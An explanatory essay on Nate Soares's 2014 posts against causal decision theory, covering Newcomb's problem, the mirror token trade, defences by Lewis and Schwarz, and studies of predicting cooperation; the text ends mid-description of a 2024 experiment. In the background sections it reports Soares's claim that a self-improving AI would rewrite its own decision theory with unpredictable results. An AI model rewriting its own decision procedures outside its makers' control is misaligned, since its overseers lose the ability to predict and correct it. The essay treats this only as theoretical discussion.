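# Nate Soares's "Newcomblike problems are the norm" and his case against causal decision theory

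## The three posts and the decision theory they assume

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and preferences. One of its main approaches is causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. In September 2014 Nate Soares published three blog posts arguing that people who follow CDT do badly when others know something about how they decide, and that most dealings between people are of this kind.

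Soares was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making very capable AI systems safe. His biography for Purdue University's *Dawn or Doom* seminar that month lists his subjects as decision theory, goal stability, corrigibility (roughly, whether an AI system lets its makers correct it) and value loading (getting the right values into it). He had previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to the podcaster Jim Rutt. He later became MIRI's president.

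### How the posts came about

Soares wrote the posts for his blog, Minding Our Way, and copied each one to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The copies are dated 13, 20 and 24 September 2014 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum.

In the first post, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares explains CDT and gives one case against it, in which an agent trades tokens with an exact copy of itself. In the second, *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, he discusses Newcomb's problem, a choice between taking one box and taking two. He doesn't reach the claim he set out to defend until the third, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*. He calls a choice "Newcomblike" if others act on knowledge of how you decide, and that knowledge reached them through a channel you do not control.

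In a note at the top of the LessWrong copy of the first post, Soares explains that he meant to write one short piece, which grew into a short introduction to decision theory. He had often been explaining MIRI's research to outsiders, and some of them told him they had seen plenty of decision theory on LessWrong without ever understanding what it had to do with AI. He wrote the posts to explain the connection. Replying to a comment on that copy, he said more narrowly that he wanted to persuade readers that nobody yet knew enough about decision theory to be comfortable building a system that might rapidly improve itself. He added that he did not plan to discuss updateless decision theory, a rival to CDT that several commenters had brought up. The posts therefore don't offer a replacement theory. Soares mentions in the second that some theories do better on Newcomb's problem, but he leaves them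 for later.

The three decision theory posts were an odd fit for the blog Minding Our Way, where Soares mostly wrote about guilt, motivation and rest, in posts such as "Don't steer with guilt" and "Rest in motion". He therefore began each of the three decision theory posts with the same note, warning that thoughts from his job had "leaked into the blog" and that readers might want to skip them.

The note refers to a set of three posts, but on LessWrong he had announced four or five. He ends the third by promising another, on why an artificial agent might expect to face Newcomblike problems even without human faces and social instincts, and why it would then rewrite itself to stop using CDT. He already says that nobody quite knows what the agent would use instead, and that it would not repair all of CDT's flaws.

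That further post seems never to have appeared. Soares's LessWrong posts in the following weeks were about other things. GreaterWrong lists "On Caring" and "Introducing Corrigibility" under October and "Productivity through self-loyalty" under November.

Soares presented some of the missing material in a talk, *Why Ain't You Rich?*, at Purdue's Fowler Hall on 18 September, between the first and second LessWrong copies. In the abstract, which MIRI printed when it announced the event, he claims that modern decision theories lose systematically in many games, that a self-improving machine built on such a theory would tend to replace it, and that it is unclear what the machine would end up with or whether anyone would like the result. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the third post, who had apparently watched the lecture, asked about a case in which an agent rewrites itself so that blackmail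 no longer works on it, and a blackmailer gets round this by simulating the agent as it was before the change. MIRI announced the slides, video and transcript on 7 October in *Nate Soares' talk*, and its researchers developed the subject further in later papers.

### Expected value and causes

Decision theorists use expected value to compare actions with uncertain results. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A bet on a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50.

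The difficulty is choosing which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose a pass has a value of 100 to him, the effort of studying has a value of −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Then studying has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, against 40 for not studying.

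So the probability of an outcome has to depend on the action. That dependence can be evidential without being causal. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, though the first toss doesn't influence the second. A causal decision theorist counts only causal dependence.

Soares makes this precise with a causal graph, a diagram in which nodes stand for facts or choices and arrows for causal influence. Each node has a rule that determines its value from the values of the nodes that point to it. To find out what would happen if an agent did something, you perform an intervention, which means setting the action node to a chosen value and cutting any arrows that lead into it. You then work out the values of the nodes downstream. The usual notation for an intervention, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(A = a).

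With that in hand, CDT is a short procedure:

1. Find the node A that stands for your action, and list the actions open to you.
2. Find the node U that stands for your payoff.
3. For each action a, replace A with a function that returns a whatever its input, and compute the expected value of U.
4. Take the action with the highest result.

In symbols, you choose the a that makes E[U | do(A = a)] as large as possible.

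### The palm surgery

Soares's example is a fortune teller who can read people's destinies from their palms. In the story, experiments have confirmed that this works, and nine out of ten people with a good fortune go on to do well. (Some LessWrong readers complained that real palms predict nothing.) The question is whether you should pay a surgeon to give you a better palm.

The graph has four nodes. *Surgery?* is your choice, yes or no. *Destiny* is good or bad, with even odds. *Fortune*, which is what the palm reader sees, is always good if you had the surgery and otherwise matches your destiny. The payoff is $100 with a good destiny and $10 with a bad one, minus $10 if you paid the surgeon. Arrows run from *Surgery?* and *Destiny* to both *Fortune* and the payoff. The example depends on there being no arrow from *Fortune* to the payoff.

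| | Good destiny | Bad destiny | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | $90 | $0 | $45 |
| No surgery | $100 | $10 | $55 |

An agent following CDT sets *Surgery?* to yes and gets an expected value of 0.5 × $90 + 0.5 × $0 = $45. It then sets *Surgery?* to no and gets 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $10 = $55, so it declines surgery. The odds of a good destiny don't affect this choice. If the chance of a good destiny is p, the expected value is 90p dollars with surgery and 90p + 10 without it, and the difference is always the $10 price of the operation.

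Someone who notices that good palms correlate with good lives might mistake the correlation for causation. On these numbers, they would expect the surgery to secure a good destiny and leave them with $90, so they would book it. Soares presents this as a real attraction of CDT, because an agent that asks only what its action would cause does not make this mistake. He adds that if palm reading worked, the first thing to do would be to check whether altering a palm alters a destiny. If it did, the graph would need another arrow and the calculations would change.

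The standard rival to CDT is evidential decision theory (EDT), which says to choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. An agent following EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities to evaluate how good its prospects are *given that* it takes an action, whether or not the action causes them.

An EDT agent also declines surgery in the palm story, because nothing in Soares's graph leads into *Surgery?* and the choice is therefore no evidence about destiny. The story is thus not a refutation of EDT. The two theories disagree if a good destiny also inclines people towards surgery, which makes destiny a common cause of the choice and the payoff. Suppose that 80% of people who have surgery have good destinies, compared with 20% of those who don't. The EDT agent values surgery at 0.8 × $90 = $72 and going without at 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $10 = $28, so it chooses surgery. The CDT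 agent cuts the new arrow from *Destiny* to *Surgery?* before computing the expected values, gets $45 and $55 as before, and declines.

Soares calls CDT the academic standard and says that economics, statistics and philosophy all assume it or even write it into their definition of rationality. This is too strong, at least for philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory that does without causal relations, and Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich both reject the choice that CDT yields in Newcomb's problem.

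### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. In Soares's version, an alien named Ω is extremely good at predicting people and has played the same game thousands of times without a mistake. Ω studies you for a while, predicts what you will do, and then shows you two boxes. The blue box is transparent and holds $1,000, and the red box is opaque. You may take both boxes or only the red one.

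If Ω predicted that you would take only the red box, it has put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it has left the red box empty. Ω has already made its decision by the time you choose, and it walks away. You know all of this. (Soares closes off the clever dodges as well. If you take the red box while a friend grabs the blue one, you find the red one full of hornets.)

| | Ω predicted the red box alone | Ω predicted both boxes |
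|---|---|---|
| You take the red box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One usual answer is to take the red box alone. Ω is reliable, so people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If Ω is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, the expected payoff conditional on the choice is $990,000 for one box (0.99 × $1,000,000) and $11,000 for both (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000). This is how an agent following EDT calculates.

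The other usual answer is to take both boxes. The money is either in the red box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. Let p be the probability that Ω filled the red box. An agent following CDT treats its choice as an intervention that doesn't affect p, so it expects 1,000,000p dollars from taking only the red box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 from taking both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. Decision theorists call such an option dominant, meaning that it is better than the alternative in every possible state of the world.

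The student who talked himself out of studying also argued from dominance, and he was wrong. Causal decision theorists reply that studying influences whether he passes, so he should not have held the result fixed while comparing his options, whereas taking a box does not influence what Ω did earlier. Newcomb's problem interested Nozick because it sets one respectable principle, dominance, against another, maximizing expected utility (expected value, with outcomes scored by how much the agent wants them).

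Philosophers developed CDT largely in response to this conflict. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to David Lewis that an agent should weigh each outcome by the probability that it *would* come about if the agent acted, instead of by the conditional probability. Expected utility then agrees with dominance, and both favour two boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the idea in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential one. An evidential theorist scores an action A by summing P(S | A) × U(A and S) over the possible states of the world S, so the weights shift with the action. Lewis's 1981 version of CDT instead sums P(K) × U(A and K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does, so the weights are the same for every action.

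These versions recommend the same actions wherever their background assumptions hold, so Soares's choice to work with graphs probably matters little. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper intended causal decision theory to recommend two-boxing, and Soares disagrees that it should.

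## Why causal decision theory does badly against copies and predictors

Soares opens his case against CDT with a version of the prisoner's dilemma rather than Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### The token trade

In the first of his posts on Minding Our Way, Soares calls his version the token trade. Two players sit in separate rooms, one red and one green. The red player starts with a green token and the green player with a red one. Without talking, each decides whether to give their token to Soares, who passes it to the other player. Then they cash in whatever they hold. A token is worth $200 to the player whose colour it matches and $100 to the other player.

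| | The other player gives | The other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $200 each | $0 for you, $300 for them |
| You keep | $300 for you, $0 for them | $100 each |

Let p be the probability that the other player gives. An agent following CDT sets its choice to "give" and expects 200p dollars. It then sets its choice to "keep" and expects 300p + 100(1 − p) = 200p + 100 dollars. Keeping is worth $100 more for every value of p, so the agent keeps its token whatever it knows about the other player.

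Two such agents leave with $100 each when they could have had $200 each. Soares doesn't press this point very hard. The usual defence is that the rules forbid the players to coordinate, and that people who can talk, or who expect to meet again, do better. He finds this unsatisfactory, but grants that causal decision theorists willingly accept the result. He adds that anyone who plays against one of them should also keep their token.

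In the mirror token trade, Soares then has you play against a clone of yourself. One of you is in a red room and the other in a green one. For anyone bothered by this slight difference, he suggests writing a deterministic, colour-blind computer program that plays against a copy of itself. Both players now make the same choice, so either both give and get $200 each, or both keep and get $100 each.

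The CDT agent knows all this but still does the same calculation as before. It assigns some probability p to the copy's choice, assumes its own choice doesn't affect p, finds that keeping is worth $100 more, and keeps. The copy does the same, and each gets $100.

If the agent knows that it follows CDT, it can work out that the copy will keep, set p to 0 and correctly expect $100. Soares argues that its mistake is about what *would* happen if it gave. With p at 0, it calculates that giving would earn nothing, yet every program that gives in this game earns $200.

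One reader of the LessWrong copy of that Minding Our Way post insisted that he was always better off keeping, whatever his clone did. Soares asked whether he would pay $150 to submit a program that outputs "give" or "keep", have Soares play it against itself, and collect the winnings of one of the two instances. The reader would make $50 if the program gave and lose $50 if it kept. Another commenter pointed out that a CDT agent would take this offer and win, because writing the program causes what both instances do. Soares agreed, and took it as a sign that a CDT agent would want to rewrite itself.

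Causal decision theorists' settled answer to the mirror trade is that you should not cooperate, because your cooperating doesn't cause your twin to cooperate. It is only evidence that the twin is cooperating too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious".

### The same graph in Newcomb's problem

In the second post on Minding Our Way, Soares draws a causal graph for Newcomb's problem with four nodes. *You (yesterday)* is the decision algorithm that Ω studied. It determines both *Ω*, which is either "filled" or "empty", and *You (today)*, which outputs one box or two. Those two nodes determine the fourth, the payoff. Intervening on *You (today)* doesn't change the probability that the box is filled, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

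Soares puts this graph beside the one for the mirror token trade and observes that they are the same.

| | Mirror token trade | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Common origin | the template for both copies | you, yesterday |
| Your choice | give or keep | one box or two |
| What your choice does not cause | the copy's choice | Ω's filling of the box |
| CDT's comparison | 200p against 200p + 100 | 1,000,000p against 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
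| Result of following CDT | $100 | $1,000 |
| Result of the other choice | $200 | $1,000,000 |

David Lewis had already argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles in his title are "one and the same problem", and that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Unlike Soares, Lewis considered the uncooperative choice rational, which is why he called it "ratting".

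Soares locates CDT's error in the intervention. To work out what would happen if it took one box, the CDT agent replaces the contents of *You (today)* with a function that always returns "one box" and changes nothing else. *You (yesterday)* still holds the CDT algorithm, so Ω still studies a CDT agent and leaves the box empty. The agent has therefore evaluated a world in which Ω examined one algorithm and a different one made the choice. In the mirror trade, the agent likewise replaces only its own node and leaves the copy reasoning as before, although both must make the same choice.

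CDT leaves out what Soares calls logical connections, in which two outcomes must agree because the same reasoning produces both, although neither causes the other. CDT agents assume that their action is independent of everything it doesn't cause, but this is false when a logical connection exists.

The shape of the graph alone can't establish this. In the variant of the palm story where a good destiny inclines people towards surgery, destiny is also a common cause of the choice and the payoff, and there cutting the arrow into the choice saves the CDT agent from a pointless operation. So the difference must lie in what the link consists of. The copy's choice comes from the same reasoning as yours, whereas nobody's destiny is computed from their reasoning about surgery. Ω's prediction also comes from that reasoning, at least if Ω makes it by working through how you think.

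### Redrawing the graph and pruning the outcomes

In the discussion of Soares's third post, the LessWrong user Vaniver suggested simply adding the missing connection. Vaniver thought that choosing the action with the best result under do(A = a) was fine, but that people built the graph wrongly. Leaving out an arrow implies that two things are independent, and the rules of Newcomb's problem rule out independence. With an arrow from your choice to Ω's prediction, the ordinary procedure gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. People leave the arrow out because they assume that the future can't influence the past. Vaniver thought this assumption was sensible in real life but violated by the problem.

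Soares largely agreed. He replied that once you have the right graph, you can intervene in the usual way and get the right answer. But the right graph contains connections that most people would not call causal, and he thought that working out which ones to include meant going beyond a purely causal decision theory. A commenter on the first post gave the example of a copy of you that is a light-year away. An arrow from your choice to the copy's choice would then represent a causal influence that travels faster than light.

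This disagreement is partly about a name. If "CDT" covers any theory that intervenes on a graph with all the right dependencies, then Vaniver has successfully defended it, and it takes one box. Lewis, Gibbard and Harper would not have welcomed this version. The substantive question is how to find the extra arrows in the graph, since studying physical influences will not reveal them.

Another commenter on the first post wanted to leave the graph unchanged and remove the impossible outcomes. When you play against your clone, one of you cannot give while the other keeps. Likewise, you cannot take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The commenter compared this with a chess program, which has one part that lists the legal moves and another that picks a good one. Once the impossible outcomes are removed, even a CDT agent compares only $200 with $100.

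A reader other than Soares replied that "CDT with pruning" is not yet a procedure, because it doesn't specify which branches to prune. If you prune every branch but one, all decision theories give the same answer. Often you can only show that a branch is very improbable, which doesn't justify removing it. Recognising that one copy can't give while the other keeps also means recognising the logical connection Soares was talking about.

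Another commenter noted that a deterministic program in a deterministic world has only one possible output. Strictly speaking, every other branch is impossible, including those the program needs to consider in order to choose, so an agent that pruned too many of these branches might harm itself. The chess comparison does not hold here, because the rules of chess fix the legal moves whatever the program's code, whereas in the mirror trade the code itself makes some outcomes impossible.

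### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Both commenters accepted that a good agent should get the larger sum. Many causal decision theorists reject this, saying that the CDT agent chose correctly and that the game was rigged against people who choose correctly.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers one-boxers who taunt two-boxers for being poor. He argues that two-boxers never had the option of a million, because the red box was already empty when they chose and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid implying that the choice causes the reward. Soares cites page 152 of James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) for the same defence.

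The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* explains why it is unfair to compare one-boxers' winnings with two-boxers'. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could otherwise have had only nothing. With the same boxes, the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more. Schwarz compares the one-boxer's argument to concluding that you should buy a First Class ticket because people who fly First Class are rich. Even with a perfect predictor, when the one-boxer is certain to get $1,000,000, they would still have got more by taking both boxes.

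Soares concedes that some games are unfair, and gives an example. Every player submits a program that presses either a green or a blue button. He checks which button *your* program will press, then gives $10 to everyone whose program presses the other one. You can't win whatever program you write, though many other people can. Every way of making decisions does badly in some game like this, so losing one doesn't count against the method that lost.

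Soares argues that Newcomb's problem differs from the button game, in which he punishes your particular algorithm. Ω punishes anyone who takes two boxes, whatever their reasoning, so you can win by taking one. If causal decision theorists insist that taking one box is "unreasonable", Soares lets them use the word that way and asks how he should decide if he merely wants to succeed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made much the same argument years earlier in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. His principle, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, was that a rational agent never envies someone else's "mere choices". You might reasonably envy a person's genes if Ω rewarded genes, but a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer envies only a choice that anyone could have made.

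This answers the charge that Ω has a grudge against a particular theory. It doesn't really answer Lewis, who complained that the million was already gone when he chose. If Ω expects an agent to take both boxes and the agent takes only one, the agent gets nothing. When Soares says that you can win by taking one box, he treats your choice as determining what your algorithm does everywhere, including in Ω's prediction. The causal theorist denies that you have that control.

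Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff. He had hoped to show that everyone must accept his moral, because a predictor could also reward whatever *one-boxers* consider irrational, but no such predictor is possible. Suppose a predictor announced that he would leave a million only for people who make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. Making that choice would then be excellent evidence of getting the million, which would make it rational by those same standards. One-boxers can therefore never expect in advance to be rewarded for irrationality, so they can consistently reject Lewis's moral, while two-boxers can consistently accept it.

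Schwarz reaches a similar verdict by asking what counts as facing the same choice. One-boxers do better if it means having the same information, while two-boxers do better if it means that everything outside the chooser's control is the same. He admits he has no argument for his preferred answer that doesn't assume CDT, and he thinks his opponents are no better off.

He also points out that EDT can win less than CDT, using a betting case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox either way, since winning $2 beats winning $1 and losing $1 beats losing $2. On average it loses 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1), while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains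 70 cents. This doesn't hurt Soares's case much, since he was not defending EDT, but it means one-boxers can't appeal to long-run winnings only when the winnings support their view.

### Selling a box to a CDT agent

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed a more awkward case for CDT, in which the agent loses money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

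Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of holding $3. On average, the box is worth 75 cents and the seller gains 25 cents per sale.

The CDT buyer assigns probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ to her having predicted that he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. For him, box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of at least 1/2 of containing money. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it for $1. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

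Lewis's defence doesn't help this buyer. He can't say that the riches were reserved for other people, because he could have walked away with his dollar. The case also differs from the button game. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that you can always design a game that pays people for using a rival theory, but that this doesn't give you a general way to get someone to lose money when they could decline.

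They also turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A defender of CDT could deny that the seller can predict the buyer. A buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict makes a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that ordinary CDT never requires the buyer to toss a coin, that the seller could empty the boxes if she saw him take one out, and that she can predict a deterministic program whose source code she has read.

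Schwarz gives a better defence in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He sees no appeal in buying a box, and he denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends it. The buyer in the story uses the probabilities he had before he began to deliberate. Schwarz holds that deliberation changes these probabilities, and that a choice must look best by the ones you have when you make it. Melissa Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses this idea against a different challenge to CDT. In her example, Death plans to meet a traveller in either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a reliable prediction, made weeks before, of where he will go. The more confident the traveller becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the more he expects Death to be there, and the better Damascus looks.

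The same thing happens with the boxes. As the buyer leans towards box 1, it looks more likely to be empty and box 2 more likely to be full. If he leans towards declining, both look full. So on Schwarz's version of CDT, the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit and does better than an EDT agent, who declines. If she can foresee it, no option is stable. Schwarz is tempted to say that declining is still better than buying, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle what to do here. That is a gap in the theory if you want it to guide a predictable computer program.

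Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another repair, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. He then declines to buy, because each box is probably empty according to at least one set. Both this theory and Schwarz's version still recommend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also recommend keeping your token against an exact copy, since keeping is worth $100 more at every value of p.

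## Are most dealings between people Newcomblike?

Soares thinks most dealings between people are Newcomblike, and that the exceptions are odd, simplified cases. At the start of the third post on Minding Our Way, he considers the objection that nobody has met Ω or played against an exact copy of themselves. He replies that perfect mind-readers only make CDT's failure easier to see. A problem can be Newcomblike even when others have only patchy knowledge of what you will decide.

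The argument counts against CDT only if four things are true. People must leak information about what they are going to decide, and others must act on it. Someone who was going to decide differently would have to leak different information. The value of the others' response must also outweigh what the CDT agent gains from its usual choice.

### What people give away

It is easy to believe that people leak information about themselves and that others use it. People form first impressions almost instantly, and they read posture, tone of voice and microexpressions (brief facial movements that are hard to control). Anyone with a fixed routine is predictable even to someone who never sees their face. People also seek this information out, since they like to get to know someone before hiring them or sharing a flat with them. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads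 to approve a project. He met each lead in person and changed the pitch to suit what he thought that lead would like, which in his terms put them in Newcomblike situations.

Soares concedes that CDT loses nothing in many of these situations. Often the others' knowledge barely affects your payoff, or you never notice that you faced a decision. For example, few team leads worry about which pitch they would have heard if they had been a different kind of manager. And when the leaked information does matter, people mostly do well anyway, because they care about honour, fairness and their reputation.

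The Google example has a further weakness. Soares presumably learned the leads' tastes partly from what they had said and approved. A lead who follows CDT can see that today's approval will affect next month's pitches, because this is ordinary causal influence.

Soares also mentions poker and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, because good players learn to control signals that most people can't. But such a signal is a problem for CDT only if it goes out *before* the decision and still matches it. Suppose a player bluffs, becomes nervous, and loses because her opponent notices. Her bluff caused the nerves, so a CDT player would take them into account when deciding whether to bluff.

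A better example is a driver who asks for shelter at a farmhouse after their car breaks down on a rainy night. Soares calls this case only "somewhat" Newcomblike and doesn't explain it, but presumably the farmer has to judge how the driver will behave before letting them in.

The farmhouse resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), you are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost you the equivalent of $1,000,000. A CDT agent knows beforehand that it will gain nothing by paying once it is in the city, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it in the desert. She leaves an EDT agent there too, because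 once in the city it would already know it was safe, and learning that it had paid would only be bad news.

### The job interview

Soares works through one everyday case with numbers. A job candidate comes across as confident or shy, which determines whether the interviewer likes them. During the interview, the candidate then acts boldly or timidly. The job is worth $100,000, and a shy candidate who acts boldly gets laughed at, which costs them $10.

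| | Comes across as confident | Comes across as shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Let q be the probability that the candidate has come across as confident. A CDT agent expects 100,000q − 10(1 − q) dollars from acting boldly and 100,000q from acting timidly. Acting timidly is never worse and usually slightly better, so the agent acts timidly.

But Soares stipulates that people who know they will be timid come across as shy, while people who know they will be bold come across as confident. So the bold candidate gets the job and the timid one gets nothing.

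The link between demeanour and choice doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose demeanour matches the later choice with probability s, whichever choice the candidate makes. Bold candidates then average 100,000s − 10(1 − s) dollars and timid ones 100,000(1 − s). Bold candidates do better when s is above 100,010/200,010, or about 50.0025%.

Soares writes that social information is "at least correlated with the truth" and that this is enough to cause problems for CDT. That is true of the interview, where an impression barely better than a coin toss is enough, but not of his token trade. On the same assumption, players who give their token away get 200*s* dollars on average and players who keep it get 100*s* + 300(1 − *s*), so the givers do better only if *s* is above 75%.

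| Problem | Cost of the choice CDT rejects | Value of a favourable response | Match needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | $10, if you seem shy | $100,000 | 50.003% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000, if you get the ride | $1,000,000 | 50.025% |
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 50.05% |
| Token trade | $100 | $200 | 75% |

If the choice reduces a person's payoff by c whatever the others do, and the others' favourable response adds b, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2b). A weak correlation is therefore enough when c is much smaller than b, but not when the two are similar in size. We can use these thresholds to tell which kind of person ends up richer on average, but causal decision theorists don't accept average wealth as a test of rationality.

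### Would you have leaked something different?

In the first version of the post, Soares required only that the leaked knowledge be correlated with your eventual action. The LessWrong commenter dankane objected that this condition was far too general, because it also covered the smoking lesion.

The smoking lesion is a thought experiment set in a world where smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to you and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. On a simple reading, smoking is the wrong choice under EDT and the right choice under CDT. The theories disagree because of a common cause, as in the palm story, where a good destiny inclines people towards surgery.

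Yudkowsky and Soares agree with CDT here. Some defenders of EDT do too, arguing that you can already feel whether you crave a cigarette, so you learn nothing more about the lesion by lighting one. Yet the case looks much like Newcomb's problem, where something in the past both settles whether you get the million and correlates with your choice. If correlation were all that mattered, the argument for taking one box would also be an argument against smoking.

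According to dankane, Soares had to show that the signals people pick up would change if the person's disposition changed. Soares agreed and added a clause to his definition. The knowledge now has to be correlated with your action in such a way that, if you were going to act differently, "you would have leaked different information". This rules out the lesion, since a smoker who was going to abstain would still have had it. (Yudkowsky and Soares later tried to explain why a prediction depends on your choice in a way that a lesion does not.)

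A second commenter, DavidS, showed how hard it can be to tell whether the clause holds. In his story, an eccentric billionaire called Mr. Psi interviews his guests for hours about their lives, religious views and favourite philosophers. He then offers each guest a transparent box containing $1 and an opaque box, which contains $1,000 if he predicted that the guest would take it alone. Over 463 games, he has been right 40 of the 71 times he predicted one box and 247 of the 392 times he predicted two. Guests who took only the opaque box averaged $216, and those who took both averaged $113.

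That looks like a good reason to take one box, but Mr. Psi's records show that he ignores every answer except the one about religion. He puts the $1,000 in the box for guests who believe in God and leaves it empty for atheists. He does better than chance because believers evidently take one box more often. Once you know his method, you should take both boxes, because the contents depend on your religion, which your choice of boxes won't change. His record easily meets the test of correlation but not the condition in Soares's clause.

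dankane suspected that ordinary judgements of character work in a similar way. In his model, a person's values affect both what they say and what they do. Someone who cares about being trustworthy doesn't go on about the danger of being a sucker, so others come to trust them, and they also keep their word. Someone who lacks that value gives themselves away in conversation. If this second person kept their word on one occasion, others would have formed the same impression of them beforehand, so keeping it would gain them nothing. They would do better with different values, but they don't need a different decision theory. Similarly, dankane thought that the interview candidate's shyness might come from fear of being laughed at. Candidates who have that fear already know that they are shy, and acting boldly would only cost them $10.

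One of Soares's examples fits dankane's model at least as well as it fits his. He knows two people who can't hold down a job, who think they are making the best choice each time they let someone down, and who blame bad luck for the way others treat them. He says they would benefit from *becoming* trustworthy, and admits that people can't do that suddenly. This advice about character doesn't show that keeping one particular promise would have changed the impression they had already made.

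### Can people read a stranger's intentions?

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people can predict if a stranger will cooperate. In the best-known experiment, from 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students who didn't know each other talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Afterwards, they made their choices and predicted what the others would do. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, a hundredth of those in the token trade.

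Frank, Gilovich and Regan found that the students predicted better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) pooled that study's data with five later studies of the same kind, including three of their own, in *We can see inside*. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results varied a lot between studies. One of the three new experiments found no ability to predict, with an odds ratio of 0.90, while another found an odds ratio of 4.0.

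If players were equally good at spotting cooperators and defectors, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean they were right about 60% of the time. That would be more than enough for Newcomb's problem but is well short of the 75% needed in the token trade. At 60%, a player in the trade would average $120 by giving and $180 by keeping, even if every partner cooperated exactly when they predicted cooperation. Real partners may also predict cooperation and exploit it.

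It is also unclear what signals the players were picking up from each other. They knew during the conversation that a game was coming, so some had probably made up their minds before the conversation ended. If someone had already decided to cheat and showed it, the decision may have caused the signal, and a CDT agent could take that effect into account when deciding. Soares's argument depends on signals that people give off before they decide.

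Manson, Gervais and Kline came closer to testing this in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013). They also had students talk in groups of three, but didn't tell them about the game until afterwards, so nobody could have planned for it while talking. The students could not tell who would defect. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions generally seem to be less accurate when the game comes as a surprise, or when the judges never meet the player face to face. This may be because people give away plans they have already made more than they give away how they would decide.

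In a newer experiment, reported in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed 94 students in the last few seconds before they chose whether to split $10 with a partner or try to take it all. Afterwards, 422 people recruited online guessed what each student had done. Some were given a silent clip of two or three seconds, others a photograph, others only the student's gender, and others only an identification number.

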